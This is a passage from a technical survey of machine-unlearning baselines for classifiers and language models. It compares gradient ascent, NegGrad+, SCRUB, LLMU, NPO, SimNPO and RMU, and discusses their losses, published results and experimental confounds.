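Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and a method that trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, batches of 32 and five passes, the first a warm-up at a lower rate. The best forget quality they obtained on the 1% split was far below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

| Model and duration | Forget quality on the 1% split, all four methods |
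|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, five passes | Below 0.001 |
| Llama-2-7B, five passes | Never above 0.01 |
| Phi-1.5, up to ten passes | Never reached 0.05 |

Model utility stayed fairly stable on this split. On the 5% split, some final models, including some trained with gradient ascent, had high forget quality but low utility. Some runs produced gibberish after only two passes, even when they used retain data. For example, after two passes of KL minimisation, Llama-2-7B answered a question about a fictitious author's future plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running".

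Methods with a retain term did better overall than gradient ascent alone, and Maini and colleagues identify gradient difference versus gradient ascent as the direct comparison. The retain term protected some knowledge better than others. When they applied gradient difference to Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, ROUGE scores fell sharply on the retained fictitious authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. The drop was largest for the facts closest to the forget set, even though the retain term used examples of that kind.

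Gradient difference also zigzagged. Utility dropped steeply while forget quality rose, then gradually recovered as forget quality declined. This pattern is expected if the retain gradient starts small and grows as the model deteriorates. The result therefore depends on when the run stops, and a study that reports only the final model may miss a better one from earlier in the run.

These results do not establish how well the combination can work. The five-pass runs on the 1% split made at most ten updates. Maini and colleagues tried learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and lower, used the same rate for every method, and did not vary the weights. Such choices can matter a lot. When *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* later searched for settings separately for each method, combined ascent and descent performed best overall.

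### Later results with other settings

Yao and co-authors (2024) compared seven unlearning methods on Yi-6B, using the arXiv papers, GitHub files and books for which they had estimated retraining targets. They found that combining gradient ascent with gradient descent on in-distribution data (retained text from the same domain as the forget set) made the result less sensitive to hyperparameters.

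This is useful because the target accuracies on all three forget sets are less than eight points below the original model's, so a successful run has to lower accuracy slightly and then stop. Ascent alone can pass through that range in a few updates. A retain term from the same domain counteracts the ascent updates to many of the same weights, which slows the decline, so more settings end near the target. But lower sensitivity to settings does not guarantee a better result from the best setting, so the combination still needs its own search.

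Tran and Woo's results allow a direct comparison between fine-tuning and the combination. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and used a random 30% of the training images as the forget set. Their own framework can add either gradient ascent or "noisy regularisation" to retain-set training. Noisy regularisation shrinks the weights slightly and adds random values at every update. The average gap in the table is the mean distance from the retrained model on the three accuracies and a membership-inference score.

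| Method | Retain-set accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.930 | 0.470 | 0.546 | 0 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 0.888 | 0.609 | 0.562 | 0.050 |
| Fine-tuning and ascent | 0.916 | 0.547 | 0.541 | 0.024 |
| Fine-tuning and noise | 0.881 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.024 |
| Fine-tuning, ascent and noise | 0.885 | 0.518 | 0.536 | 0.027 |
| SCRUB | 0.909 | 0.642 | 0.570 | 0.054 |
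| SalUn | 0.569 | 0.507 | 0.486 | 0.115 |

Adding gradient ascent to fine-tuning halved the average gap, and this simple mixture did better than SCRUB and SalUn. It matched fine-tuning with noise. Adding noise to the mixture made the result slightly worse, and Tran and Woo acknowledge that combining ascent and noise brings no further improvement. When the forget set was half of the data, fine-tuning with noise did slightly better than the mixture, with a gap of 0.026 against 0.031.

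Adding the ascent term raised retain-set accuracy from 0.888 to 0.916, although ascent should not by itself help the model on the retain set. Because the forget step is so small, part of the improvement may be due to chance or some other difference between the runs. The table does not report variation between runs.

The ascent term added nothing when whole classes were removed. With 30% of the classes in the forget set, fine-tuning alone reduced test accuracy on those classes to zero, and the average gap was 0.012 without ascent and 0.013 with it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning left a deleted class almost intact. Tran and Woo fine-tuned for 100 passes instead of 10 and removed many classes at once. Comparing the combined method only with gradient ascent or the original model would not have shown that retain-set training produced the entire effect.

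### Isolating the contribution of a new method

Suppose a new method and the combined control start from the same original model, use the same forget and retain examples, and make the same number of updates with the same retain term. Neither then has an advantage in data or aims, so if both have well-chosen settings, a reliable difference between them must come from the new method's design. Beating only fine-tuning or only gradient ascent would not show this, because each uses just one of the two sets, while the new method uses both.

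Luo and colleagues provide two comparisons of this kind. They train a small network to assign a probability to every combination of a colour and a shape, then use each unlearning method to delete one combination at a time. They draw samples from the resulting model and flag a combination as deleted if it appears unusually rarely. A request counts as covered if the test flags the requested combination at least 90% of the time and its false-alarm rate is no higher than 5% for every request to delete a different combination. The table gives the percentage of requests covered, averaged over three training runs. All the methods below except retraining used 80 updates.

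| Method | 16 combinations | 64 combinations | 256 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 52.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | 60.42 | 2.08 | 16.54 |
| NPO with the same retain term | 97.92 | 21.35 | 2.47 |
| NegGrad+ on 10% of the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The version of NPO in the table differs from NegGrad+ only in its forget term. Both use the same retain loss and the same 0.95 and 0.05 weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of that term. NPO's forget gradient starts out equal to that of gradient ascent and shrinks as the target becomes less probable. NPO covered more requests than NegGrad+ with 16 or 64 combinations but fewer with 256, so the advantage of its forget term depends on the size of the task. A comparison with gradient ascent alone would have favoured NPO at all three sizes.

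In the last row, Luo and colleagues keep the NegGrad+ loss but update only the 10% of weights with the largest forget gradients, as SalUn does. With 16 combinations, the test detected the requested deletion 19.85% of the time, down from 99.96%. This mask made unlearning much less effective with these settings, although a masked method might need a higher learning rate or more updates.

NegGrad+ scored low because it made some retained combinations too rare. It removed the requested combination almost every time, but its worst false-alarm rates were between about 7% and 18%. Fine-tuning removed too little, and with 256 combinations the test detected only 12% of its deletions. Much of that failure came from training for too few updates. In a further experiment with a slightly different test, extending fine-tuning from 80 to 800 updates raised its coverage of the 256 requests from zero to 100%.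 A method that beats fine-tuning stopped at 80 updates may therefore lose its advantage when fine-tuning runs longer.

Kurmanji and colleagues report a case in which SCRUB, a more elaborate method, clearly beats the combination, NegGrad+. They used five classes of CIFAR-10, swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes, and made those 100 images the forget set. They tuned NegGrad+ in the same way as SCRUB. On 200 test images from the two classes, the original ResNet model confused one class with the other 92 times on average, and the retrained model did so 18.3 times. Fine-tuning reduced the number to 79.3, NegGrad+ to 69.0 and SCRUB to 19.7. All of these models classified the retained images from the two classes perfectly, so general damage does not explain SCRUB's lead.

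This is good evidence for SCRUB as a whole, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. SCRUB differs from NegGrad+ in its forget term, its additional KL term on the retain set, its alternating passes and its final repair stage. Running NegGrad+ with SCRUB's schedule would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the loss.

SCRUB's advantage did not extend to every privacy test. In one experiment, Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of a class and left the rest of the class in the retain set. A membership-inference attack on the ResNet model was right 78% of the time after SCRUB, 66.7% after NegGrad+ and 54% after retraining. They corrected this with a procedure called rewinding, which saves the model after every pass. At the end of the run, the procedure measures the error on unseen images from the same class and returns to the saved model whose forget-set error is closest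 to that value. This lowered the attack's accuracy on SCRUB to 58.7%.

Rewinding would work just as well with NegGrad+, since choosing a saved model is separate from the loss that produced it. But the published comparison uses rewinding only with SCRUB, so part of SCRUB's final advantage may come from choosing a better stopping point. The comparison should use rewinding with both methods.

The combination is a practical control because it needs only a loss that the researcher can raise and lower. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* reports that SCRUB was hard to adapt to networks that output a mixture of probability distributions, whereas NegGrad+ can use the network's original training loss. Researchers can therefore run NegGrad+ even on unusual models that have no established unlearning method.

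## Running LLMU as a language-model baseline

LLMU is a common choice of published baseline for language models because it was one of the first unlearning methods designed for text. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) developed it in *Large Language Model Unlearning* to stop models from giving harmful answers, reproducing a copyrighted novel or stating falsehoods.

LLMU is designed for developers who have examples of bad answers but no examples of good ones. Developers can collect bad answers cheaply from user reports, but they often have to pay writers for good ones. The forget set therefore consists of prompts paired with unwanted answers. These pairs represent a type of behaviour and need not come from the model's training data. Instead of a retain set, LLMU uses "normal data", prompts and answers from a different domain.

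### The three losses

LLMU combines gradient ascent on the unwanted answers, training towards unrelated answers, and a KL term on the normal data. For a prompt x and an answer y with n tokens, the answer loss at weights w is

ℓ(x, y; w) = −Σᵢ ln p_w(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where i runs from 1 to n. Let L_F(w) be this loss on the forget set and L_U(w) the loss on the same prompts paired with unrelated answers. Let K_N(w) be the divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the current model's on the normal data. LLMU minimises

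−ε₁ · L_F(w) + ε₂ · L_U(w) + ε₃ · K_N(w),

where the three ε values are adjustable weights. The published formulas add up the losses over tokens and examples instead of averaging them, so long answers count for more than short ones.

The unrelated answers come from the normal data, and L_U averages over several of them for each prompt. For the third term, Yao and colleagues first tried ordinary cross-entropy on the normal data, but it did not preserve performance well, and the KL term worked better. The KL term uses q · ln(q/p), where q is the original model's probability for a word and p is the new model's, so the penalty is large when the original model gives a word high probability and the new one gives it almost none.

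### A one-prompt example

Suppose the forget set contains the question "How can I steal money from a casino cashier?" with the answer "Get a job there first". The unrelated answer is "Watermelon seeds pass through your body", and the normal data include a question about what language people speak in Brazil.

At the start, the model gives "Get" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of its answer to the casino question. With all three weights at 1, the terms have these effects:

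- Ascent pushes the logit of "Get" down with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.
- Training towards the unrelated answer pushes the logit of "Watermelon" up with a strength of almost 1. Because the probabilities must add up to one, it also pushes the logit of "Get" down with a strength of 0.9.
- The KL term has no effect until the model's answers to normal questions change. If the probability of "Portuguese" then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the term pushes its logit back up with a strength of 0.2.

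When the model is confident in an unwanted answer, the unrelated answer pushes the unwanted one's probability down harder than ascent does. But once the probability of "Get" has fallen to 0.1, ascent pushes it down nine times as hard as the unrelated answer does.

Yao and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. For a small step, gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted answer in proportion to the squared length of that loss's gradient. If the gradient has length 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.0001 times the step size. Training on an unrelated answer whose gradient has length 1 and points in exactly the opposite direction adds about 0.01 times the step size, a hundred times as much. However, a random answer's gradient may not point that way. If the random answer begins with the same words as the unwanted one, training on it makes those words more likely.

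The LLMU paper gives a second reason for the loss term that trains the model on unrelated answers. A model can stop giving a harmful answer by losing that particular content or by losing its ability to write coherent text. Unrelated answers are still grammatical, so training on them should make the loss of coherence less likely.

### Answer tokens and matching formats

The sums above cover only the answer. The model reads the prompt, but its predictions of the prompt's words do not count towards the loss. Yao and colleagues found this much more effective than using the whole text. If a question has 12 tokens and its answer has 8, 60% of the terms in a whole-text loss would come from the question. Ascent would then make the model worse at predicting phrases such as "how can I", which also occur in harmless questions. *Confess What You Know* (2026) still computes gradient ascent on answers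 alone.

The normal data should have the same format as the forget data. If the forget set contains questions and the normal data are passages from novels, the model can satisfy all three losses by producing nonsense whenever it sees a question. It would look as if it had forgotten the harmful material, and the KL term would not penalize this because the novels contain no such prompts. Yao and colleagues therefore used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, as normal data for harmful questions, and BookCorpus, a collection of novels, for Harry Potter.

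Matching the genre may not be enough. In the published samples, the BookCorpus passages are all lower case with spaces before the commas, while the Harry Potter passages have ordinary capitals and punctuation. A model could tell the two apart by typography alone. Testing the unlearned model on other novels with ordinary capitals would show whether it had learned this shortcut.

### How long to run it

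Gradient ascent has no lower bound at which it would stop by itself, which is one reason *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison of 14 methods. The forget loss is also a poor guide to when LLMU has run long enough. When Yao and colleagues applied ascent directly to OPT-1.3B, the loss on harmful answers passed 60 after about 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful answers. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the model produced only whitespace in their place. By then it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

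The forget loss measures the probability of one recorded answer, but a harmful question usually has many possible harmful answers. A model can assign the recorded answer a very low probability and still express similar content in other words. Yao and colleagues therefore kept training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had risen sharply. A safer approach would be to generate answers to harmful and ordinary questions at regular intervals and use them to decide when to stop.

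### The 2023 test on harmful answers

Yao and colleagues tested LLMU on OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B, using harmful question-and-answer pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset as the forget set. They then gave each model 200 harmful questions from the forget set, 200 unseen harmful questions and 200 ordinary ones. A moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF classified the answers as harmful or not.

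In the table, diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the answers to the forget-set questions. The utility reward comes from a network that predicts how highly people would rate the model's answers to ordinary questions, and less negative values are better.

| Model | Condition | Harmful answers, forget-set questions (%) | Harmful answers, unseen questions (%) | Diversity | Utility reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
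| OPT-1.3B | Original | 47 | 53 | 0.787 | −3.599 |
| | Fine-tuning on BookCorpus | 34.5 | 34.5 | 0.582 | −5.260 |
| | LLMU without unrelated answers | 1 | 3 | 0.118 | −3.838 |
| | Full LLMU | 6 | 7 | 0.832 | −2.982 |
| OPT-2.7B | Original | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0.823 | −3.610 |
| | Fine-tuning on BookCorpus | 15 | 16 | 0.572 | −5.408 |
| | LLMU without unrelated answers | 1.5 | 4 | 0.206 | −3.281 |
| | Full LLMU | 3 | 4 | 0.275 | −2.959 |
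| Llama 2 7B | Original | 54 | 51.5 | 0.355 | −3.338 |
| | Fine-tuning on BookCorpus | 51 | 52.5 | 0.394 | −2.936 |
| | LLMU without unrelated answers | 2 | 1 | 0.953 | −4.252 |
| | Full LLMU | 1 | 3 | 0.240 | −3.438 |

Yao and colleagues label the third condition "GA" and call it plain gradient ascent, but it also includes the KL term. They say they set only ε₂ to zero, and their appendix gives the KL term a weight of 1 for all three models, so the GA rows do not measure the effect of gradient ascent alone.

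Both versions of LLMU reduced harmful answers to between 1 and 6%, and the effect carried over to unseen questions. But the answers were mostly whitespace or meaningless strings. Yao and colleagues consider this acceptable, because a developer with only bad examples has no information about what a good answer would be. Baseline comparisons therefore need a measure of output quality as well as the harmful-answer rate, since a model that left every answer blank would have a rate of 0%.

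A high diversity score does not rule out useless answers. Llama 2 scores 0.953, but its printed sample answers mostly repeat "texttt", a fragment of formatting code, without spaces. The score probably counts each unbroken string as one distinct token. Full LLMU scores 0.832 on OPT-1.3B, yet five of the seven sample answers to forget-set questions are blank.

The utility reward also needs careful interpretation. The ordinary test questions come from TruthfulQA, the source of the normal training data, and Yao and colleagues mention a split into training and test questions only for the harmful data. They measured how similar each model's ordinary answers were to the original model's. For Llama 2, this score fell from −0.421 to −1.319 under full LLMU, so its answers changed considerably although their reward barely did. In one sample, OPT-1.3B gave a blank answer after full LLMU when asked who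 lives at 4 Privet Drive.

Full LLMU had a better utility reward than the version without unrelated answers on all three models. Yao and colleagues credit the unrelated answers, but the comparison does not isolate their effect because other settings also changed. On OPT-1.3B, full LLMU used one-tenth of the learning rate. On the other two models, it used a higher weight on gradient ascent, 2 instead of 0.1 on OPT-2.7B and 2 instead of 0.05 on Llama 2.

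### BookCorpus fine-tuning as the control

Yao and colleagues used retain-set fine-tuning as their control, and chose BookCorpus as the retain set because it was part of OPT's training data. The control lowered OPT-2.7B's harmful-answer rate from 52.5% to 15%. LLMU lowered it to 3%, and without the control a reader might have credited LLMU with the whole drop. On Llama 2, the same control had almost no effect.

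The drop on OPT-2.7B probably reflects a change in writing style more than forgetting. After training on novels, the OPT models answered questions with fragments of fiction, including dialogue and invented characters. A moderation model is less likely to flag such text as harmful, but the text is useless as an answer, and the utility reward fell sharply.

The control also trained on novels, whereas LLMU's KL term used TruthfulQA. It ran for 2,000 batches, compared with 1,000 for LLMU, and its learning rate on the two OPT models was ten times that of full LLMU. A closer control would train on TruthfulQA for the same number of batches as LLMU, with no forget term.

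### The Harry Potter test

For copyrighted text, Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned the three models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and treated the results as the original models. They used part of the book as the forget set. To test for leaks, they gave each model 200 characters of the book and compared the next 200 characters of its output with the true text. They scored the match with BLEU, which is based on shared sequences of words, and counted a completion as a leak if its score exceeded a fixed threshold. The table gives leak rates for 100 prompts from the forget set.

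| Model | Original (%) | Fine-tuning on BookCorpus (%) | LLMU without unrelated answers (%) | Full LLMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 15 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| OPT-2.7B | 74 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 81 | 81 | 0 | 1 |

LLMU almost eliminated leaks, but in all six runs diversity fell from between 0.667 and 0.828 in the original models to 0.007, or about one distinct token in every 140. LLMU without unrelated answers made OPT-1.3B repeat the word "Harry", and full LLMU made OPT-2.7B repeat quotation marks. Llama 2's utility reward on BookCorpus passages stayed close to its original value of −4.657, at −4.664 without unrelated answers and −4.827 with them.

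Fine-tuning raised OPT-1.3B's leak rate from 15% to 78%, although it used no Harry Potter text. Yao and colleagues explain that the original model wrote poor completions, mostly short and unrelated to the book. Training on novels made it better at continuing a story, so it wrote longer passages about Harry Potter, which they describe as pure hallucination. But if invented passages count as leaks, the threshold is too low to distinguish memorised text from text in a similar style. The original model's 15% leak rate therefore does not show how much of the book it had memorised.

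Llama 2's rate stayed at 81% after fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence about fine-tuning because the control run used a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁶, one-hundredth of LLMU's. In the printed samples from the forget set, the fine-tuned model's completions match the original's almost word for word, so the run had hardly changed the model. A run at LLMU's learning rate would have been a fairer test of whether further training alone could cause forgetting.

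### False answers, templates and RLHF

In a third experiment, the forget set contained false answers to misleading questions, and TruthfulQA again supplied the normal data. The original models gave false answers to between 49.5 and 60% of the forget-set questions. Fine-tuning on BookCorpus lowered this to 48% for all three models, and LLMU lowered it to between 10.5 and 15%. Diversity under LLMU was at most 0.058. Yao and colleagues note that the model does not need to learn any correct facts to do this. It only has to recognise misleading questions and avoid answering them, so a low rate of false answers is evidence that the model learned to filter questions rather than that it lost its false beliefs.

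For Llama 2, the two versions of LLMU had the same learning rate and ascent weight in both this experiment and the Harry Potter one, so these runs isolate the effect of the unrelated answers. Those answers made little difference to forgetting. The false-answer rate was 11.5% with them and 13% without, and the leak rate was 1% with and 0% without.

Yao and colleagues also compared LLMU on OPT-1.3B with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of good and bad answers. On forget-set questions, 4% of RLHF's answers were harmful, compared with 6% for full LLMU and 1% for the version without unrelated answers. On unseen questions, the rates were 7% for full LLMU and 7.5% for RLHF, a difference of one answer in 200. LLMU took about 2% of RLHF's computing time. The paper's claim that LLMU has a lower harmful-answer rate than RLHF rests mainly on the version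 without unrelated answers, whose answers to forget-set questions were much less diverse (0.118, against 0.868 for RLHF).

Replacing the unrelated answers with a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it", gave a better balance. With this change, 1% of OPT-1.3B's answers to forget-set questions were harmful, diversity was 0.864, and the utility reward was −3.257, slightly better than the original model's. Writing one refusal is enough to avoid most of the blank answers, so this version is the stronger baseline for harmful questions.

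### What LLMU can test

Yao and colleagues want the output to differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer, and state that they do not aim to match a retrained model. A model retrained without Harry Potter would continue a passage from the book in fluent English, so a row of quotation marks is far from the target for data removal. A bad score against a retrained reference may therefore reflect LLMU's aim more than how well the researcher ran it.

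A retrained model can also be the wrong target when the goal is better behaviour. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared against a retrained model in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, a study of harmful answers from Llama 2's chat version. A reward model scored the original model at −20.4 and the retrained model at −18.2. Gradient ascent scored higher, at −16.0, when the researchers selected and weighted examples by how much unlearning them improved behaviour. They also conclude that a model needs to learn what to write as well as what to avoid, and it cannot learn what to write from LLMU's random answers.

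LLMU is therefore most useful as a baseline for suppressing a type of output. Comparing a new method with LLMU shows whether the method does this with less damage than LLMU's combination of gradient ascent, training on unrelated answers and a KL term. Switching off one term at a time shows which of them the new method improves on. The 2023 experiments didn't include a run with unrelated answers and the KL term but no ascent. Training on unrelated answers can lower the probability of an unwanted answer by itself, as in the casino example, so those experiments don't establish that LLMU needs ascent.

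### A 2024 rerun

In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) repeated the harmfulness test with the same two datasets, 100 prompts per group and GPT-4 as the judge. Full LLMU, which they call "GA+Mismatch", again cut the share of harmful answers to forget-set questions, from 54% to 3.5% on OPT-2.7B and from 57% to 3.5% on Llama 2 7B. But it badly damaged answers to ordinary questions. Their perplexity, which is high when a reference model predicts a text poorly, rose from 31.5 on OPT-2.7B and 19.8 on Llama 2 to more than 1,000 on both.

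This conflicts with the 2023 LLMU paper's finding that utility stayed close to the original. The settings may explain part of the difference. For OPT-2.7B, Liu and colleagues list a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both their method and the baselines, 100 times the rate in the LLMU paper. But for Llama 2 their rate was one-tenth of the LLMU paper's, and the answers still collapsed. The choice of measure also matters, since the LLMU paper judged ordinary answers by reward and similarity instead of perplexity.

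The fine-tuning control used safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF instead of novels. These match the format of the forget set and avoid answers that read like fiction. Fine-tuning on them lowered the rate of harmful answers from 54% to 18.5% on OPT-2.7B and from 57% to 52% on Llama 2, close to the BookCorpus results, while perplexity on ordinary questions improved. However, LLMU is meant to work without good examples like these safe answers. Any drop in harmful answers may come from learning to answer safely, so this control measures more than catastrophic forgetting.

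### Different methods under one name

Later studies often change LLMU but keep its name. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, dropped the loss on unrelated answers because their forget data were passages of text rather than questions and answers. Their limitations section lists the ascent loss as the missing one, apparently by mistake. They trained LoRA adapters on Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for up to 5,000 steps, saving the model every 500. They fixed the KL weight at 1 and tuned the ascent weight.

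Doshi and Stickland describe a method with the same losses as the version of LLMU that its paper calls "GA" and Maini and colleagues call KL minimisation. They accepted a saved model if its accuracy was below 20% on the forgotten subject and above 50% on MMLU, and it scored above 5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Guessing would give about 25% on the forgotten subject, so this rule favours models that fail to answer over models that have lost the knowledge and guess. Rewording the questions later recovered some of the lost accuracy.

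The meaning of "mismatch" also varies between papers. In the LLMU paper, "GA+Mismatch" is the full method. Pang and colleagues use "Mismatch" to mean training on unrelated answers and ordinary training on the retain set, without gradient ascent. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) lists LLMU and Mismatch as separate baselines that both include the unrelated-answer loss term. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), the mismatch loss pushes the model's outputs on forget prompts away from the original model's, without using unrelated answers.

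| Name in the source | Ascent on unwanted answers | Other training on forget prompts | Training on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GA+Mismatch", Yao and colleagues | Yes | Towards unrelated answers | KL term |
| "GA", Yao and colleagues | Yes | None | KL term |
| "GA+Template", Yao and colleagues | Yes | Towards a fixed refusal | KL term |
| "LLMU", Doshi and Stickland | Yes | None | KL term |
| "KL minimisation", Maini and colleagues | Yes | None | KL term |
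| "Mismatch", Pang and colleagues | No | Towards unrelated answers | Ordinary loss |

A citation to the LLMU paper does not show which version a study ran. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) and Pang and colleagues cite it for plain gradient ascent, while Feng and colleagues cite it as a source for GradDiff. A reader who sees only the name and the citation could mistake a collapse under gradient ascent alone for a failure of LLMU.

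*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tested LLMU and two other baselines on Zephyr-7B but not on the larger Yi-34B, because they had performed poorly on the smaller model. The Zephyr-7B results apply only to the versions and settings tested.

A paper that uses LLMU should report the training details that any gradient ascent run needs, as well as which of the three losses it included, their weights, and where the unrelated answers and normal data came from. The settings from the original harmfulness runs are a starting point. Full LLMU used 1,000 batches of one or two examples, with weights of 1 on the unrelated answers and the KL term. The ascent weight was 0.5 for OPT-1.3B and 2 for the other two models. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the OPT models and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama 2, which was trained with LoRA. One run with these values is unlikely to show how well LLMU can perform, because Doshi and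 Stickland needed about ten runs for each combination of model, method and dataset, and found that performance varied considerably between saved models from the same settings.

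## Choosing further language-model baselines

Outperforming LLMU is weaker evidence for a new method than it was in 2023. Models unlearned with LLMU often respond to forget prompts with blanks or repeated tokens, so a newer method can look better simply by producing readable text. All three of LLMU's losses are computed from the model's output probabilities, so a comparison with LLMU doesn't show how a new method compares with methods that target the model's internals. LLMU is also missing from the shared test code in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which implements nine other unlearning methods for *TOFU*, *MUSE* and WMDP.

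A few baselines are enough if they use different forgetting methods. GradDiff (combined gradient ascent and descent) raises the forget loss without limit. NPO and SimNPO also lower the probability of the unwanted answer, but their updates get smaller as that probability falls. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations without using the answer's probability.

### NPO

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents NPO, a method designed to prevent the collapse that gradient ascent causes. NPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected.

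Let r be the current model's probability of a whole answer divided by the original model's probability of it, so that r = 1 before training starts. If r₊ is this ratio for the preferred answer and r₋ for the rejected one, DPO minimises the average of

−(1/β) · ln σ(β · ln r₊ − β · ln r₋),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive setting. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model.

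A forget set contains unwanted answers but no preferred ones, so Zhang and colleagues drop the r₊ term. They also double the scale, which gives the NPO loss for one forget example:

(2/β) · ln(1 + r^β).

This loss never falls below zero, whereas gradient ascent has no lower limit. Its gradient is the gradient used in ascent multiplied by an adaptive weight,

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start, W = 1, so the first NPO step is the same as a gradient ascent step. As the answer becomes less likely, W shrinks, which weakens the update.

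For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has lowered an answer's probability by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Then r^β = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 and W = 0.27/1.135 ≈ 0.24, so the push is about a quarter of what it would be under gradient ascent. A factor this large is plausible because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token answer reaches it if each token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.33.

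β determines how early the push weakens. The table gives W for the three values of β that Dorna and colleagues tried.

| Fall in the answer's probability | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By a factor of e⁵ (about 150) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| By a factor of e²⁰ | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |

As β approaches zero, W stays close to 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. A large β makes training more stable but may stop the forgetting too soon.

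NPO slows the model's drift but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression when the forget examples have little in common. In that setting, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Each doubling of the number of updates therefore doubles the distance under ascent but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO.

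The adaptive weight depends only on the forget answers and does not directly protect anything else, so NPO usually needs a retain term. On the 10% split of *TOFU* with Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO with an ordinary retain loss was the only method that reached a forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving utility. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but raising it to 5 lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the style of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model behaves roughly like a retrained one.

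The comparison plots each method at the pass where its forget quality peaked. Finding that peak requires a retrained model, and plotting peaks helps unstable methods most. On the 1% split, gradient ascent with and without a retain loss peaked at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply, while NPO reached a plateau. NPO's practical advantage is therefore larger than a comparison of peaks suggests, because a user without a retrained model could easily miss the sixth update.

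### SimNPO

NPO measures forgetting by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its original value. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that this is the wrong measure, because the original model knows some forget examples much better than others. An answer the model barely knew needs little unlearning, but NPO starts with W = 1 for every example and lowers the probability of every answer. They call this problem reference model bias.

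SimNPO removes the original model from the loss and averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens. If P is the current probability of an answer with n tokens, the loss for one example is

−(2/β) · ln σ(−(β/n) · ln P − δ),

where δ is an adjustable margin. With δ at zero, the adaptive weight becomes 2q^β / (1 + q^β), where q is the typical probability of a token in the answer (the geometric mean). Suppose β is 3.5, one of the values in *OpenUnlearning*. A well-memorised answer with q = 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.82, while a barely known one with q = 0.3 starts with 0.03. SimNPO therefore concentrates on the memorised answer from the first update.

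Averaging over tokens also changes how the method treats long answers. Suppose the probability of every token falls from 0.9 to 0.74 in both a 20-token answer and a 100-token one. The short answer becomes less likely by a factor of about e⁴ and the long one by about e²⁰. With β at 0.1, NPO gives them weights of 0.80 and 0.24, while SimNPO gives both the same weight. NPO therefore slows down much earlier on the long answer, although each token has changed by the same amount.

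This suits data removal in one respect, because a retrained model should differ little from the original on examples that the original never memorised. But a high probability does not always come from memorisation. If the model would answer confidently even after retraining without the example, SimNPO still lowers the probability of that answer, because its loss contains no estimate of what a retrained model would do.

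SimNPO also saves memory because it needs neither a second copy of the model nor stored probabilities. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no explicit retain objective, but Dorna and colleagues add an ordinary retain loss. A paper that uses SimNPO as a baseline should therefore specify which version was used.

### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Before training, the researcher chooses one layer and draws a random vector u, which stays fixed during training. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that u has length 1 and that its elements come from random draws between 0 and 1.

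Let h be the current model's activation for a token at the chosen layer, and h₀ the original model's. RMU minimises

average of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget tokens + average of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain tokens,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and c is a positive setting. The forget term pulls every forget activation towards the same point, c·u. The retain term holds the other activations near their original values.

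Suppose each activation has only two numbers, u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 10, so the target is (8, 6). One forget token starts at (3, −4) and another at (−1, 2). Their squared distances from the target are 125 and 97, and training moves both towards it. If training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same input for both tokens and have little information to answer the question with. A retain token that starts at (1, 2) has a loss of 0 if it stays there and 1 if it moves to (2, 2).

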